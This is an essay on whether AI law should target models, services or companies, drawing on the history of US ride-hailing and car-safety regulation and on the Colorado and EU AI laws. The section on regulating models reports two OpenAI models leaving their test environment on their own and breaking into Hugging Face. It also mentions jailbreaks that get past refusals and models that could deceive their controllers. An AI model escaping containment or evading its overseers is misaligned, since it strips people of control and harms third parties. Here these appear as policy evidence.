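# Regulating AI Models or the Services Built on Them: The Ride-Hailing Record

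## What can be regulated in a car ride and in an AI service

Every law on artificial intelligence needs a trigger, which determines when its duties apply. The trigger can be a model, the trained program at the core of an AI product. It can be an AI service, the product that people use, which a company assembles from one or more models plus software, data, instructions and safeguards. Or it can be the company itself. The choice of trigger determines who has to comply. A rule on models falls on the few firms that train large ones. A rule on services falls on a far larger and more mixed group of software makers, banks, hospitals and employers. A rule on companies covers everything a firm does, including work it has never released.

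The choice matters because these parties can see and change different things. A firm that trains a model does not know which job applicants an employer turned down last week, and the employer cannot look up what data the model was trained on. If the law places a duty on a party that cannot carry it out, it creates paperwork without stopping the harm.

In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The bills cover matters as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI systems, but news reports call them all "AI legislation". One draft in Congress, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption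 of state laws* (2026). Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides or forbids the rules of a lower one.

Ride-hailing raised a similar problem about a decade earlier. Uber and Lyft match passengers with drivers by app, and each ride can be separated into a car, a driver, a company and a trip. Federal law continued to govern the car's design, while cities and states fought over who could regulate the ride. The industry has since grown large enough to leave a long record. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, puts the trips and deliveries of Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi at more than 28 billion in 2024. In the United States, ride-hailing made up 0.4% of all the trips people took in 2022, nearly eight times the share of taxis and limousines.

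### An AI service, from training to use

A software firm might sell an employer a tool that sorts job applications, and run that tool on a model it rents from another company.

The chain starts with a developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that trains a foundation model. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and can serve many uses; EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Developers scrape their data from the web or buy it from specialist suppliers, and most rely on a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many laws use it as a threshold because regulators can measure it.

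At this step the developer controls nearly everything. It picks the data and the training goal, and it decides which tests the model has to pass before release. It also decides how to release the model, which affects every later step. If it keeps the model on servers it controls and rents out access, it can change the model for every customer at once or cut a customer off. It can instead publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download, run and modify, but then it cannot shut those copies down.

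A downstream developer is a company that modifies someone else's model or builds a service on it. The recruitment-software firm writes the model's instructions on what to look for in a CV, connects the model to the applicants' files, adds filters, turns the output into a score and designs the screen on which a recruiter reads it. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data, such as a client's past hiring decisions. The firm therefore controls what goes into the model and what happens to its answers. It has no control over what the model learned before, and seldom knows much about it.

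The last party is the deployer, the organisation that puts the service to use, which here is the employer. It chooses which vacancies go through the tool, what the cut-off score is, and whether a person reads the applications that score below it. (Curl and Rozenshtein, who divide the supply chain into seven stages from chip designers to end users, use "application deployers" for the firms that turn models into products. The narrower meaning used here is closer to the EU's.) The applicant controls only her own CV and may not know that the tool exists.

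One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, the service built on them. In hiring, the roles are more often split among different companies, which makes it hard to tell where a fault began. Suppose the tool marks down people with a gap in their employment, and most of those people are women. Curl and Rozenshtein list several ways for bias to get into an automated decision: unrepresentative data, prejudice that the data accurately reflect, and the objective the builders set. Any of these could have entered when the developer trained the model or when the software firm fine-tuned it, and the employer could have worsened the effect with a harsh cut-off. A rejected applicant could not tell from the letter which of these had happened.

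The developer also cannot settle the matter in advance by making the model "fair". Researchers have counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another. Someone has to choose among them for a particular use, which the developer does not know.

States have regulated different parties to prevent AI discrimination. Illinois passed a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California issued anti-discrimination regulations for automated employment systems. In both states, the rules apply when AI is used in employment. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care. It also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

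All of this assumes that one can tell where the model stops and the service starts. Often one can't. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, against 43 for "AI model", and many of the latter define a model only by its relation to a system. Their own proposal is simple. A model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, the design that fixes how the parameters combine. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles what goes in and what comes out. (Their "system" is near enough what is here a service.)

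By that definition, the recruitment firm that writes instructions for the rented model has changed only the service. If the firm fine-tunes the model, it changes the parameters and therefore the model, so a law that puts duties on the model's provider could apply to either the firm or the original developer. The EU's AI Act, which gives providers and deployers separate obligations, has to deal with this case.

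Courts and regulators have also had to consider the boundary between a model and the service built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew out the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. It lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures, although Sun and colleagues observe that the data may still have been inside the model, where changes to the service could not remove them. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, argued that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, distinct from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but lost the EU, Canadian and Australian markets. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to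 differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence of how well the argument works.

### An app-booked ride, from factory to kerb

A passenger in Houston books a ride on her phone, and a stranger picks her up in his own car. Both the federal and state governments have made rules that affect the ride.

The federal government's part began years earlier, at the factory. The governing statute, which dates from 1966 and is now the United States Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* chapter (2023), directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards. In practice, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does this. Each standard sets a minimum level of performance. It must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms, so that a test can settle whether a vehicle passes. In 2021, for example, Congress told the department to require rear guards on truck trailers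 that keep the trailer out of a car's passenger compartment when the car runs into the back of it at 35 miles per hour, either squarely or with only half the car's width making contact. The provision sets the crash that the guard must withstand and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer.

Once a standard is in force, *49 U.S.C. § 30112* prohibits anyone from making a car for sale or selling a new one unless the car meets the standard and carries a certificate. Under *49 U.S.C. § 30115*, the manufacturer must certify the car on a label or tag permanently fixed to it, and nobody may issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know it is false.

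NHTSA does not pre-approve new vehicles or technologies. Under this system, which it calls self-certification, it picks vehicles from the fleet and tests them itself. A manufacturer has to approach the agency only if a design will not or might not comply. It can then ask for an exemption, which lasts two or three years and in most cases covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Bode, a Techdirt writer critical of Tesla, reported that in September 2026 NHTSA was investigating the company's Cybercab, a robotaxi (a vehicle that carries paying passengers with software as the driver), after Tesla had put it on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

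Standards cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and recalls are there for the rest. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even when no standard covers the defective part. The statute defines a defect broadly, to include defects in performance, construction, components and materials. But a recall relies on owners to bring their cars in, and many don't.

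Under one clause on recalls, a defect in a part that came with the car counts as a defect in the car, and the carmaker counts as the maker of the part. The carmaker is therefore responsible for a recall over defective brakes even if it bought them from another firm.

The preemption clause lets a state or city set its own standard for an aspect of performance covered by a federal standard in effect "only if the standard is identical". Texas, for example, can't require shorter stopping distances than the federal standard does. The clause doesn't apply to aspects of performance that no federal standard covers. States may enforce identical standards, and a government may require better performance from vehicles it buys for its own use. Complying with a federal standard doesn't protect a manufacturer from common-law liability, so an injured passenger can still sue.

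Federal rules also apply less to used cars. According to the text on govinfo, the federal publishing site, the ban on selling a car that fails the standards stops applying after the first purchase by someone who isn't buying to resell. The Houston driver may have bought his car third-hand. By the time a passenger gets in, the federal design rules have mostly had their effect, and the driver and the state are responsible for the car's condition.

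States govern almost everything about how people use cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guide for state legislatures, describes how federal and state responsibilities are divided. The federal agency writes and enforces vehicle standards, which are the same in every state, and manages recalls. States license drivers through their own tests, register vehicles, pass and enforce traffic laws, and regulate insurance and liability. They may also inspect vehicles.

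Local governments had long regulated car rides by licensing taxis, because a car that cruises the streets for fares raises issues that an ordinary private car does not. *Ridesourcing services*, Deighton-Smith's case study for the OECD, describes the usual rules as a cap on the number of licences, regulated fares, and a duty to accept all customers. Governments also used licensing to get wheelchair-accessible vehicles onto the road, by offering licences for them on easier terms or by requiring large fleets to include some.

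The ride-hailing company fit none of these categories. It built no cars, owned few or none, and maintained that its drivers were independent contractors. It owned the app, which it used to match riders with drivers and process payments. Because part-time drivers used private cars they already had, supply could rise and fall with demand by the hour, which was not possible with a capped taxi fleet. Regulators could treat such a firm as a taxi company, as a software company, or as something new.

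Regulators mostly created a new category, which state laws call a transportation network company, or TNC. California's utilities regulator wrote rules for it in 2013, and Colorado passed the first state law in 2014. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had some kind of TNC legislation, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. In Texas, cities acted first, and 20 of them approved their own rules between 2014 and 2016. In May 2017 the legislature passed a statewide law that nullified all of those rules. The Houston passenger's ride therefore falls under federal rules for the car and state rules for the driver and the company, while the city, which licenses taxis, has no say over her trip.

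Wheelchair access suffered from the change. The duty to provide it was attached to the taxi licence, which ride-hailing cars don't need. Deighton-Smith cites a 2018 report on New York City in which testers who asked for an accessible vehicle got one from Uber in 55% of cases and from Lyft in 5%. Taxis also had a poor reputation for access, so the figures don't prove that the old system worked. Still, no city had decided to give up on accessible rides; customers had moved to a kind of company that the rule didn't cover.

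### Where the comparison fits and where it doesn't

| In the ride | Who regulates it in the US | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Federal government | Foundation model | Poor |
| Driver | States | Deployer, such as the employer | Fair: both decide how to use a thing that others made |
| Ride-hailing company | States, and cities where the state allows it | Company that runs the AI service | Partial: Uber makes no cars, but OpenAI makes both model and service |
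| Trip | States and cities | One use of the service, such as one rejected application | Good: each has a time, a place and someone who may come to harm |

The comparison in the bottom row is the sound one. People who use cars to make a point about AI rely mostly on the top row, which fails in several ways.

A car has one purpose. The federal statute covers vehicles built primarily for public roads, so an agency knows to test whether the car stops and whether the people inside survive a crash. The model behind the hiring tool also drafts contracts and writes code, and there is no equivalent of stopping distance to test across those uses. Curl and Rozenshtein call it extremely difficult to define "safe enough" for a developer's model, since any set of tests can miss a new kind of failure and developers may learn to tune their models to the tests.

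Cars can't be copied the way model files can. Each car carries a label, and a recall covers a known number of cars in known countries. A developer that rents out access to its model is in a better position than any carmaker, because it can repair the model for all its customers overnight. A developer that has published an open-weight model is in a far worse position, because the copies carry no label and it has no control over them.

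A car needs a driver, and the law can test the driver's judgement separately from the machine, through the licence. An employer using the hiring tool has handed over much of the judgement, since the model produces the ranking. Some AI services complete whole tasks without a person stepping in, which leaves no driver to license. Cars are heading the same way. The Trump administration is working on federal requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The states used to regulate behaviour on the road.

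It is also debatable whether the model corresponds to the car, and car law can support quite different answers about who is responsible, depending on the comparison. The model could instead be the engine, a part that the downstream developer buys and builds a vehicle around. The suppliers' clause would then put the recall duty on the recruitment-software firm. But a carmaker can order brakes to its own specification and test them to destruction, whereas a small software firm takes the rented model as it is. The model could also be compared to a rental car. Under another clause of the same statute, a company that rents out cars is not liable, merely as their owner, for harm that occurs while a customer has the car, so long as the company was neither negligent nor criminal. Applied to AI, that rule would protect a careful developer from liability for much of what its customers do.

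People who write about AI regulation divide into three camps over what should trigger it. Supporters of use-based regulation want rules to depend on an AI service's purpose, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In ride-hailing, they would license the driver and police the trip. Supporters of model-based regulation want rules to depend on properties of the model, such as its training compute, because a flaw or dangerous ability in the model passes into every service that uses it. Their closest parallel is the federal vehicle standard. Supporters of company-based regulation, which the literature calls entity-based, want rules to depend on features of the firm, such as its spending on AI research, and would hold the whole organisation accountable for its conduct, much as state laws came to do with Uber and Lyft. The camps disagree about which approach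 to emphasise, but a legislature can combine them. The EU's AI Act, for example, has separate obligations for models and for the systems that contain them.

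## The case for regulating uses

Supporters of use-based regulation point out that the same foundation model can be used to write poems and to screen tenants. A bad poem does little harm, but a family wrongly rejected by a landlord can lose a home and may never learn that software was involved. A rule on the model has to treat both uses alike. Regulating tenant screening directly lets lawmakers require landlords to check the applicant's records and have a person review the result.

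Rules on uses also have regulators ready to enforce them, because banks, hospitals and insurers already answer to officials who know their industries. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, has shaped how AI tools handle patient data even though it predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine.

Licensing models is also hard to enforce because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. A government could refuse a licence to a domestic company and still find the same model running on computers it can't locate. To get around this problem, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (February 2026), proposes sorting uses into tiers by risk, with heavier duties in the higher tiers, and finding points of control where those duties can be enforced.

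Under such a scheme, using a model to write a poem would carry almost no duties, while using one to screen tenants would carry many. Regulators have points of control because commercial uses depend on other people's cooperation. A firm that sells tenant screening needs a cloud host, a way to take payment and landlords who will buy, and a regulator can find all of them. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a private computer needs much less cooperation, so the scheme works better on institutions than on criminals.

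The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the argument more bluntly in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. It says the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers. The firm has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI start-ups, which would have to comply with rules on model development. The comparison also fits some harms better than others. The victim of a hammer attack knows what happened, but a rejected tenant may not know she has grounds to complain, and existing law alone does little for her unless someone is required to tell her.

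### Function and consequence

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make the academic case in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They begin with older, task-specific AI, which a company trains to predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will default. These tools are used in hiring, credit and housing, but one law can cover them all because they all help make decisions about people and raise concerns about fairness, explanation and accountability.

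General-purpose models break that pattern. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and write computer code. The worry is unsuitable content in the stories, invented facts and exposure of clients' secrets in the legal work, and security holes in the code. A rule that covers all these uses has to leave out whatever makes each of them risky. The uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues expect rules on general-purpose models to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

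Supporters of regulating uses prefer technology-neutral rules, which govern an activity and its consequences whatever technique people use. A compute threshold can miss a small, cheap model that runs misinformation bots and catch a large one that does climate research. It also gives companies a reason to switch to techniques the rule doesn't cover. EU law on genetically modified crops, for example, targets plants that breeders alter with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covers.

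Wheelchair access worsened in much the same way when passengers switched from licensed taxis to ride-hailing. A duty on anyone who carries passengers for pay would have covered Uber from its first day.

Wang and colleagues argue that an evaluator can check a loan model against past loans with known outcomes, but tests of general-purpose models measure broad abilities, which are often a weak guide to performance in real work. Instructions and fine-tuning also change a model's behaviour after the test. On these grounds they criticise SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. The governor vetoed it. An essay in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can certify how a system will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use and compares this to how governments regulate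 driving and medicine.

Wang and colleagues would still allow rules on the technology itself if rules on use are impractical for the risk in question, if the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and if the rule does more good than damage. Help with making a biological weapon might qualify, since punishment after a pandemic comes too late. This is a large concession, because such dangers are much of the reason people propose regulating models. The remaining disagreement is mostly over how many risks fall under the exception.

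Even for bioweapons, they want regulators to look beyond the model. An attacker has to turn an idea into a genome and the genome into a live organism, then grow, test and release it. Several of those steps need materials and laboratories, so governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and enforce laboratory security. These are physical versions of the points of control. They also warn that AI could weaken these barriers, for instance by finding a route that uses materials nobody controls.

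### Why a model can't tell a phishing email from an ordinary one

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view by considering misuse. Their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, uses the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might be an ordinary request to open a file before a deadline. The harm is in the file, which the model has no access to, so a developer who wanted to stop its model from writing phishing emails would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

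Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of web addresses, which protect people whether a human or a model wrote the message.

They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they want the model to refuse to produce. They also say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model and others at the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Given the exceptions, the two essays disagree less than their titles suggest.

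The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes a model that only writes one email. Some AI services now carry out long tasks. If a service built the fake web page as well as writing the email, the company running it would see much of the fraud, and the company hosting the model might see more. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is far easier to detect misuse afterwards, from the hundreds of requests one account has made, than to build that judgement into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That duty applies whatever the host's customers do with the model, so it doesn't fit easily into a purely use-based scheme. They also acknowledge that the rest of society pays for downstream defences, and they know of no legal tool that would make developers pay their share.

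Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect more of AI than they did before. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL, they describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they do, nobody can rely on keeping such models out of the wrong hands. Kapoor and his colleagues see alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, as one part of a broad set of defences, and want resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm, to become central.

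The same piece also criticises people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that technology fit around them, citing bans on AI legal advice as an example. This is a warning for use-based regulators, because those who know a field well may also be attached to the way it works now.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado tried to put use-based regulation into a statute in 2024. Its AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about someone or were a substantial factor in one. The act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), defined such a decision as one that materially affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, a job, a loan, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

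The Act required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Each could earn a legal presumption of having taken that care, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the hiring example, the recruitment-software firm would have had to give the employer the information needed for an impact assessment, publish how it managed discrimination risks, and report any it discovered. The employer would have needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review. It would also have had to notify applicants, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

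None of this took effect. The legislature first set a start date of 1 February 2026, then moved it to 30 June. Businesses objected to the risk-management and assessment duties (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, 2026). In April 2026 xAI sued (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026), and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

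By then, the governor's task force had spent six months on a new framework, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and both chambers passed it by wide margins. The governor signed it on 14 May, according to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still applies to consequential decisions, though it drops legal services from the list. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A score that ranks job applicants would normally count, but a spell-checker or a spreadsheet that a person analyses by hand does not.

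The recruitment-software firm now has to tell the employer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on (as far as the firm knows), and where it is likely to fail. The employer has to post a notice that it uses the tool. If the tool helps to reject an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the decision and may not default to the tool's output.

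Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description is generous, since both laws apply to the same kind of decision and the old one was more concerned with outcomes because it required companies to guard against discrimination. The new law mostly requires them to disclose information.

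The statute also shows how a use-based law treats foundation model developers. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designs, markets or contracts for the component to go into a tool for consequential decisions. A model company has no duties under the law if a recruitment firm rents its model and builds a hiring tool without its actual knowledge, but it does have duties if it signs a contract to supply hiring tools.

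In a discrimination suit under existing state law, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts onto the other.

Colorado also defers to existing regulators. The law exempts medical devices regulated by the federal Food and Drug Administration and treats insurers as compliant if they follow the state's own rules on insurance algorithms. A lender can meet the notice requirement with the notice that federal credit law already demands, if that notice contains enough information. The new law drops a clause in the 2024 Act that treated a bank as compliant if its regulators examined it under suitable guidance on AI. From January, banks will have to disclose AI's part in decisions about customers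 and let customers correct errors, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

As of December 2026, the law has passed but is not yet in force. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has until that date to adopt the detailed rules. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time job.

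### The EU's high-risk tier

The EU's AI Act uses much the same trigger and keeps the preventive duties that Colorado dropped. Its high-risk tier covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It also covers a list of uses that includes hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. A tool on the list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people, so hiring software that scores applicants counts as high-risk.

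Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In the hiring example, this is the recruitment-software firm. It must identify and reduce risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical records, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, test it for accuracy and security, and complete a formal assessment before selling it. The employer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs, watch for problems, and tell workers and applicants that the tool is in use. An employer that substantially modifies the tool, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties.

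These rules have also been delayed. The Act became law in August 2024 and was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. On that timetable the recruitment firm has another year to prepare. Neither Colorado nor the EU has an enforcement record yet by which to judge its law.

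### The burden on small deployers

Critics of use-based regulation say that it sounds modest but ends up regulating every employer who is hiring and every landlord with a flat to let. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights another writer's thesis that rules based on use or risk may sound friendlier to the market, but the approach "often results in a far broader regulatory scope".

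Colorado bears this out, at least in the number of organisations covered. Its law has no exemption for small organisations and applies to nonprofits too, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. A three-person letting agency in Denver that scores applicants with bought software is a deployer. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses will get the final rules only shortly before they take effect, and asks for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw says gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. The Chamber lobbies for business and would be expected to object, but Crenshaw also says that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs,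 and without one the total burden is unknown.

Defenders of use-based rules can answer that counting the regulated firms doesn't measure the burden. The software company writes its documentation once, for all its customers. The Denver agency has to post a notice, explain its rejections, keep records for three years and, within reason, have a person review the rejections. Discrimination by the agency was already illegal, and under the new statute using an automated tool is no excuse. Rules on the model would not remove that liability. They also would not help a tenant the agency rejected because its file on them contained somebody else's eviction, since the model's developer never sees the file.

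A legislature can also exempt small firms. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's, apply only to businesses that cross one of three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The drawback is that a wrong rejection harms a tenant just as much when the landlord is small.

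A harder problem for defenders of use-based regulation is that Colorado eased the burden of its law by removing the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination in advance. It kept the duties that help a person who has already lost the flat or the job. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), are asking the state for stronger rules. The EU instead leaves most of the preventive work to the firm that builds the service. There are far fewer such firms than employers or landlords, and they know what the tool is for. This is the best reply that supporters of use-based regulation have for tools that make decisions about people, and not all of their opponents propose a different approach for those tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which argues for company-based regulation, excludes systems that perform narrow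 tasks from its proposal.

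## The case for regulating models

A law that regulates how AI is used applies only when someone is using it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own, had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during testing, so there was no employer or bank for a use-based law to hold responsible.

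Supporters of model-based regulation hold that some dangers come with a model whatever a company sells it for, and that a law that covers only specific uses will miss them or act too late. They also argue on practical grounds that nobody can list all the uses of a general model, that a handful of developers are easier to supervise than countless services, and that only the developer can change how the model is trained.

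### Dangers that come with the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for regulating models. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the rules would cover, and others at universities and policy institutes. The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or deceiving the people who are supposed to control the model. The definition uses "could" so that duties would apply before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities.

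Anderljung and colleagues argue that as developers add data and computing power, a model's average error falls smoothly, but a particular skill can improve quite suddenly. This happened with unscrambling words and with answering questions in Persian. Some researchers think these jumps are an artifact of tests that accept only exact answers and give no credit for getting closer. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact answers are often what counts. Users also find new abilities after a model is released. For example, they discovered that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. Giving a model a calculator or a search engine also lets it do more, without any change to the model itself. A regulator that monitored only hospitals and power stations might therefore fail to anticipate a dangerous ability.

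Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Anderljung and colleagues accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point, illustrated with phishing emails, that harm often depends on context the developer can't see. But they argue that if safeguards can't reliably prevent misuse of the most dangerous abilities, somebody needs to find out whether a model has them before release.

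It may be too late to regulate a model after its release, because copies spread. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied access to the parameters of its LLaMA model. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but far more people could afford to run one.

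The dangers were still a forecast in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no existing model seemed to have abilities as dangerous as the ones they described. By June 2025 there was more evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI had also said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, and a high score on virology questions doesn't show that a novice could produce a virus. Still, the risks fit the exception that Wang and colleagues allow for harms that are severe, plausible and traceable to the technology.

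Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers test models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine them, and release them only on terms that match the risks found. A developer might offer a model with both safe and dangerous uses only to customers whose identity it has checked, and would withhold a model with severe risks it couldn't reduce. Because abilities can appear after release, developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment about every three months. The government would receive reports and enforce standards, and might require a license to release a model or even to develop one. Licensing would be stricter than the self-certification that American law allows carmakers.

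### Who can fix a fault

Many faults are less dramatic than a bioweapon, and for these the argument for regulating the model is about who can repair them. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models and relying on codes of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, responded with *Protect the EU AI Act*.

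The institute disputes the comparison of a model to a hammer, which Andreessen Horowitz also uses. It points out that people defend guns in the same way, by blaming the person who fires them, although limits on making and distributing guns can reduce deaths whoever holds them. The gun comparison is loaded, since most people use language models for harmless work. The institute's better argument is that a hammer maker's choices have little effect on what a carpenter builds, whereas a developer's choices about data and training affect the accuracy and security of every product built on the model. A flaw in the model can therefore affect all of those products, and if the law puts the whole burden on the firms that build them, each firm has to look for the same flaw with less knowledge of where it came from. The European Digital SME Alliance, which the institute says speaks for 45,000 enterprises,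 had raised the same objection.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie addressed a similar argument to Britain's Labour government in 2026. If the government wants AI services to resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's refusals, Ritchie argues that it can make one request to the few companies that train the leading models, or thousands of requests to firms that build services on those models but lack the expertise and access to do the work. Ritchie compares this to road safety law, which regulates how people drive and also requires seatbelts in every car.

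The seatbelt comparison works better for some faults than for others. Resistance to jailbreaks is useful in nearly every product, as a seatbelt is in nearly every crash, but the definition of fairness depends on the use. A developer also can't foresee every sensitive setting. In a collection of notes on AI definitions for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues discuss a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. Under the EU's AI Act, it is unclear whether the teacher or the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the paperwork that involves. Making the model's developer responsible instead has its own problem, because models tuned separately for every such setting would no longer be general.

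Ritchie also wants legal force behind tests that are now voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute examines leading models before release, but it can't compel a company to take part or to fix the problems it finds. Some people fear that companies would stop cooperating with the institute if a regulator could use its findings against them. To address this, Ritchie would keep the regulator and the institute separate and strictly limit what they share.

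Another argument concerns what developers do when the law regulates only their customers. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) is an essay by a researcher who studied the question with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, using a mathematical model of two firms. One firm makes a general model, and the other adapts it for a particular market, for example as software that summarises doctors' notes. Each firm decides how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum for either or both.

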